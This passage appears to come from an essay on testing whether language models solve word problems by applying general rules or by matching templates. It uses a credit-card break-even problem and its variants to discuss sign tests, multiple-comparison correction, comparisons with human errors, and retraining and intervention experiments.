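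The answer key also needs checking. One person could solve each version by algebra, while a program could calculate what both cards return at every whole dollar of spending and look for the amount at which the returns are equal.

Results from one card problem, however many times a model answers it, support conclusions about that problem only. Długosz and colleagues cite the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973 as the mistake of treating the particular words or sentences in an experiment as if they stood for language in general. The card test would therefore use about 100 stories with the same mathematical structure, on subjects such as warehouse clubs, phone plans, toll passes and gym memberships, and apply every change in the table to each story.

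Models would answer with and without a chain of thought. If a model gets the problem with rates of 2% and 2.5% wrong only when it can't write anything down, the likely cause is the calculation. If it writes out its working and still answers $4,800 when the problem includes the $3,000 cap, it has probably chosen the wrong procedure. Some reasoning models don't let users switch off their thinking, so this comparison won't be possible for every model.

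Finally, the researchers would publish their predictions before running the test. This matters most for the bundle-of-heuristics account, which can explain almost any mixture of right and wrong answers after the fact. To make it testable, they could try many combinations of fee and rate gap on half of the stories and note where the model fails. If narrow heuristics tied to particular numbers cause the errors, the same combinations should fail in the other half.

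### Counting changes in both directions

For each story, the researchers would compare the model's results on two versions, such as the original and one with different rates. Stories that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, don't show which version is harder, so the comparison depends on the stories it gets right only once. If the two versions are equally hard, then for each of these stories the model is as likely to have solved the original as the variant.

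An exact sign test calculates how often chance alone would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Suppose 9 problems break and 1 is gained. Ten coin tosses can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. One of these has no gains and ten have exactly one. The same number are equally uneven in the other direction, so

p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 1,024 ≈ 0.021

A result this uneven would occur by chance about once in 50 tests. If 5 problems break and 1 is gained, the calculation is

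p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 64 ≈ 0.22

and chance would produce such a split more than once in five tests. Five to one sounds like a clear result, but it is weak evidence.

This is one reason for using many stories. If a change breaks 10% of problems and gains 2%, 50 stories will typically yield 5 broken and 1 gained. With 100 stories, the counts will be about 10 and 2, for which p is 0.039. Each version of a story gets one score out of ten from its ten runs, so the runs don't count as separate problems. A problem counts as broken if the variant scores lower than the original.

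The researchers must also keep the stories whose original version the model gets wrong, since otherwise no problem could be gained.

Testing seven changes makes it more likely that at least one will produce a striking result by chance. The Holm correction, which Długosz and colleagues used for their 20 models, accounts for this by comparing the smallest of the seven p-values with 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007. A split of 9 to 1 would no longer be enough, but 11 to 1 would (p = 0.006). The researchers can avoid this stricter standard by naming one main comparison in advance. The best candidate is the $6,000 cap against the $3,000 cap, because little else differs between the two texts.

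Even a significant difference between the caps wouldn't be enough to reject rule application. With the $3,000 cap, the solver also has to notice that $4,800 is above the cap and then work out the largest possible reward. A careless rule-applier would make more mistakes because of this extra step. The wrong answers help distinguish the two accounts, because a slip in arithmetic could produce almost any number, while an ordinary template produces $4,800 and the corresponding figure in every other story.

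Ma and colleagues counted errors in this way. In one set of altered puzzles, where the original solution was to add two amounts, 95.9% of the five models' wrong answers came from adding as usual. In the altered virus puzzles, an average of 51.4% of errors repeated the whole original solution, including its answer. The second measure is stricter, because a model can start with the original method but reach a different answer.

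The strongest current models may make too few errors for this test to separate the accounts. In Yang and Wang's test, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. A model with no errors on 100 stories could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. To learn more, researchers would have to make the card terms more complicated or have the models answer without a chain of thought.

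### How people who know the rules go wrong

People who clearly know how to add and subtract also make mistakes on awkwardly worded problems. *Computational requirement and the misunderstanding of language inconsistent word problems* (Bestgen, 2009) quotes a problem from a 1987 study by Lewis and Mayer. Petrol costs $1.12 a gallon at Shell, which is 5 cents less than at Texaco, and the question is what 3 gallons cost at Texaco. The word "less" suggests subtraction, but the solver has to add. Lewis and Mayer found that 13% of undergraduates chose the wrong operation in problems like this, compared with less than 1% when the wording suggested the right one.

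Bestgen then showed that harder arithmetic makes people misread more often. In one problem, Peter earns €1,900 a month, which is €300 less than Fabrice, and the question is what Fabrice earns in two months. The correct answer is €4,400, but someone who subtracts the €300 instead of adding it gets €3,200. A harder version used €1,930 and €355. The 53 psychology students had 30 seconds for each problem and could not write anything down, so Bestgen scored each answer by whether it was closer to the result of adding or subtracting.

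Each student solved one easy and one hard problem. Of the 28 students whose answers to both could be interpreted, 14 misread exactly one problem, and 13 of those misread the hard one (sign test, p = 0.0018). In a second experiment, with 101 students and no time limit, extra calculations at the end of a problem raised the number of misreadings from 4 to 17.

If a model answers $4,800 to the $3,000-cap problem more often when the fee is an awkward number, that alone doesn't show that it isn't applying a rule. Difficult arithmetic seems to take people's attention away from reading, though a model may behave the same way for a different reason.

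Psychologists' explanations of these errors resemble the accounts of language models. According to Hegarty and colleagues, whose work Bestgen describes, unsuccessful solvers go straight from key words and numbers to a calculation, while successful ones first build a picture of the situation. Jaffe (2024), in *Inhibition Is Key*, similarly proposes that successful solvers hold back their automatic mathematical associations and work out how the quantities are related. The same person can use either approach, so a few keyword errors don't show that someone can't apply rules.

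Language models have made similar mistakes. In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) generated 500 pairs of problems that differed in one sentence. One version might say that Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice, and the other that Alice has 3 more than Bob. If the question is how many apples Bob has, the word "more" suggests addition, but the answer requires subtraction. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 Turbo solved 90.4% of the problems with helpful wording and 72.4% of those with misleading wording. Across all models and prompts, the difference was significant in 20 of 23 tests.

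Most models showed a larger gap with a chain of thought than without one, partly because they solved too few problems without one for the gap to be large. LLaMA2 13B Chat, for example, scored 16.4% and 11.8% without a chain of thought, and 67.0% and 28.6% with one.

Children find sums harder when they have to carry a digit, but carrying made a significant difference for the models in only one of 23 tests. Opedal and colleagues think the most plausible reason for the reading errors is that the training text contains more problems with helpful wording than misleading wording. In a small check of three public collections of word problems, they found 15 helpful comparisons and 3 misleading ones.

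The card test could include two wordings of the same problem. In one, Card B pays 3% and Card A pays 2 percentage points less. In the other, Card B pays 3%, which is 2 percentage points more than Card A pays. The break-even spending is $4,800 in both. A solver misled by "more" would give Card A a rate of 5% and conclude that Card B is never worth having.

People should take the whole test too, after solving a few ordinary card problems to show they know the method. They should have paper and enough time, because a chain of thought gives a model the equivalent of both. If 10% of them answer $4,800 with the $3,000 cap and a model does so 12% of the time, its errors are no evidence against rule application. If the figures are 2% and 60%, its errors are strong evidence against rule application. Ma and colleagues reported a contrast like the second. On their altered addition puzzles, the five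 models' accuracy fell from 99.1% to 1.5%, while human accuracy dropped by only 14%. But the human group was five researchers from the same laboratory, who each solved a fifth of the problems.

### What the answers alone could not settle

A model that passes every version might apply general rules, or it might have separate templates for ordinary cards, capped cards and rising rates. Testing more variants would not distinguish these explanations, because the model could have more templates, unless there were too many combinations for any model to have stored. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, since they would need to look inside the models to confirm what caused the errors.

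Retraining could separate these two possibilities. Researchers would train a model on cards with caps and on cards with sign-up bonuses, but never on a card with both. This resembles the experiments that removed a square of sums from the training data, except that it withholds a combination of terms instead of a range of numbers. Hu and colleagues require the remaining data to contain everything a model needs to learn the rule, so this test would need plenty of examples of each term alone.

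Suppose Card B pays 3% on the first $3,000 and 2% after that, and gives new customers $20. The bonus lowers the amount it has to earn back from $96 to $76. The first $3,000 of spending earns back $60, and the remaining $16 takes another $1,600 of spending, so the cards break even at $4,600.

| Terms | Break-even spending |
|---|---|
| No extra terms | $4,800 |
| $20 bonus only | $3,800 |
| Lower rate after $3,000 only | $6,600 |
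| Both | $4,600 |

All four answers differ, so a wrong answer shows which template the model used. If the model answers $4,600 and is also right on many other withheld pairs of terms, separate templates for each combination can't explain its success. If it fails, the result is less clear, because the retrained model may have learned a different method from the fully trained model.

Researchers with access to a fully trained model's internal activations could test it directly with a causal intervention. They would start with a model that gets both caps right, find the activity that represents the cap in a warehouse-club problem whose cap is too low, and copy it into the card problem with the $6,000 cap. If the model uses the same procedure to compare caps with fees in every story, its answer should change from $4,800 to "never". If it has a separate procedure for each kind of story, the copied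 activity should have little effect, although copying the wrong activity could produce the same result.

Researchers could also test whether the model uses a bundle of narrow heuristics or a single procedure by switching off the neurons that matter most for problems with a half-point rate gap. If the model uses narrow heuristics, it should then fail on half-point gaps but still solve most problems with 2-point gaps. If it uses the same division for both, it should get worse at both.

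Interpolating the reciprocals of the break-even amounts is mathematically equivalent to using the formula, so no variant could separate a model that does this from one that applies the rule. An intervention on the rate gap would also change both models' answers in the same way, so the distinction may not be worth testing.
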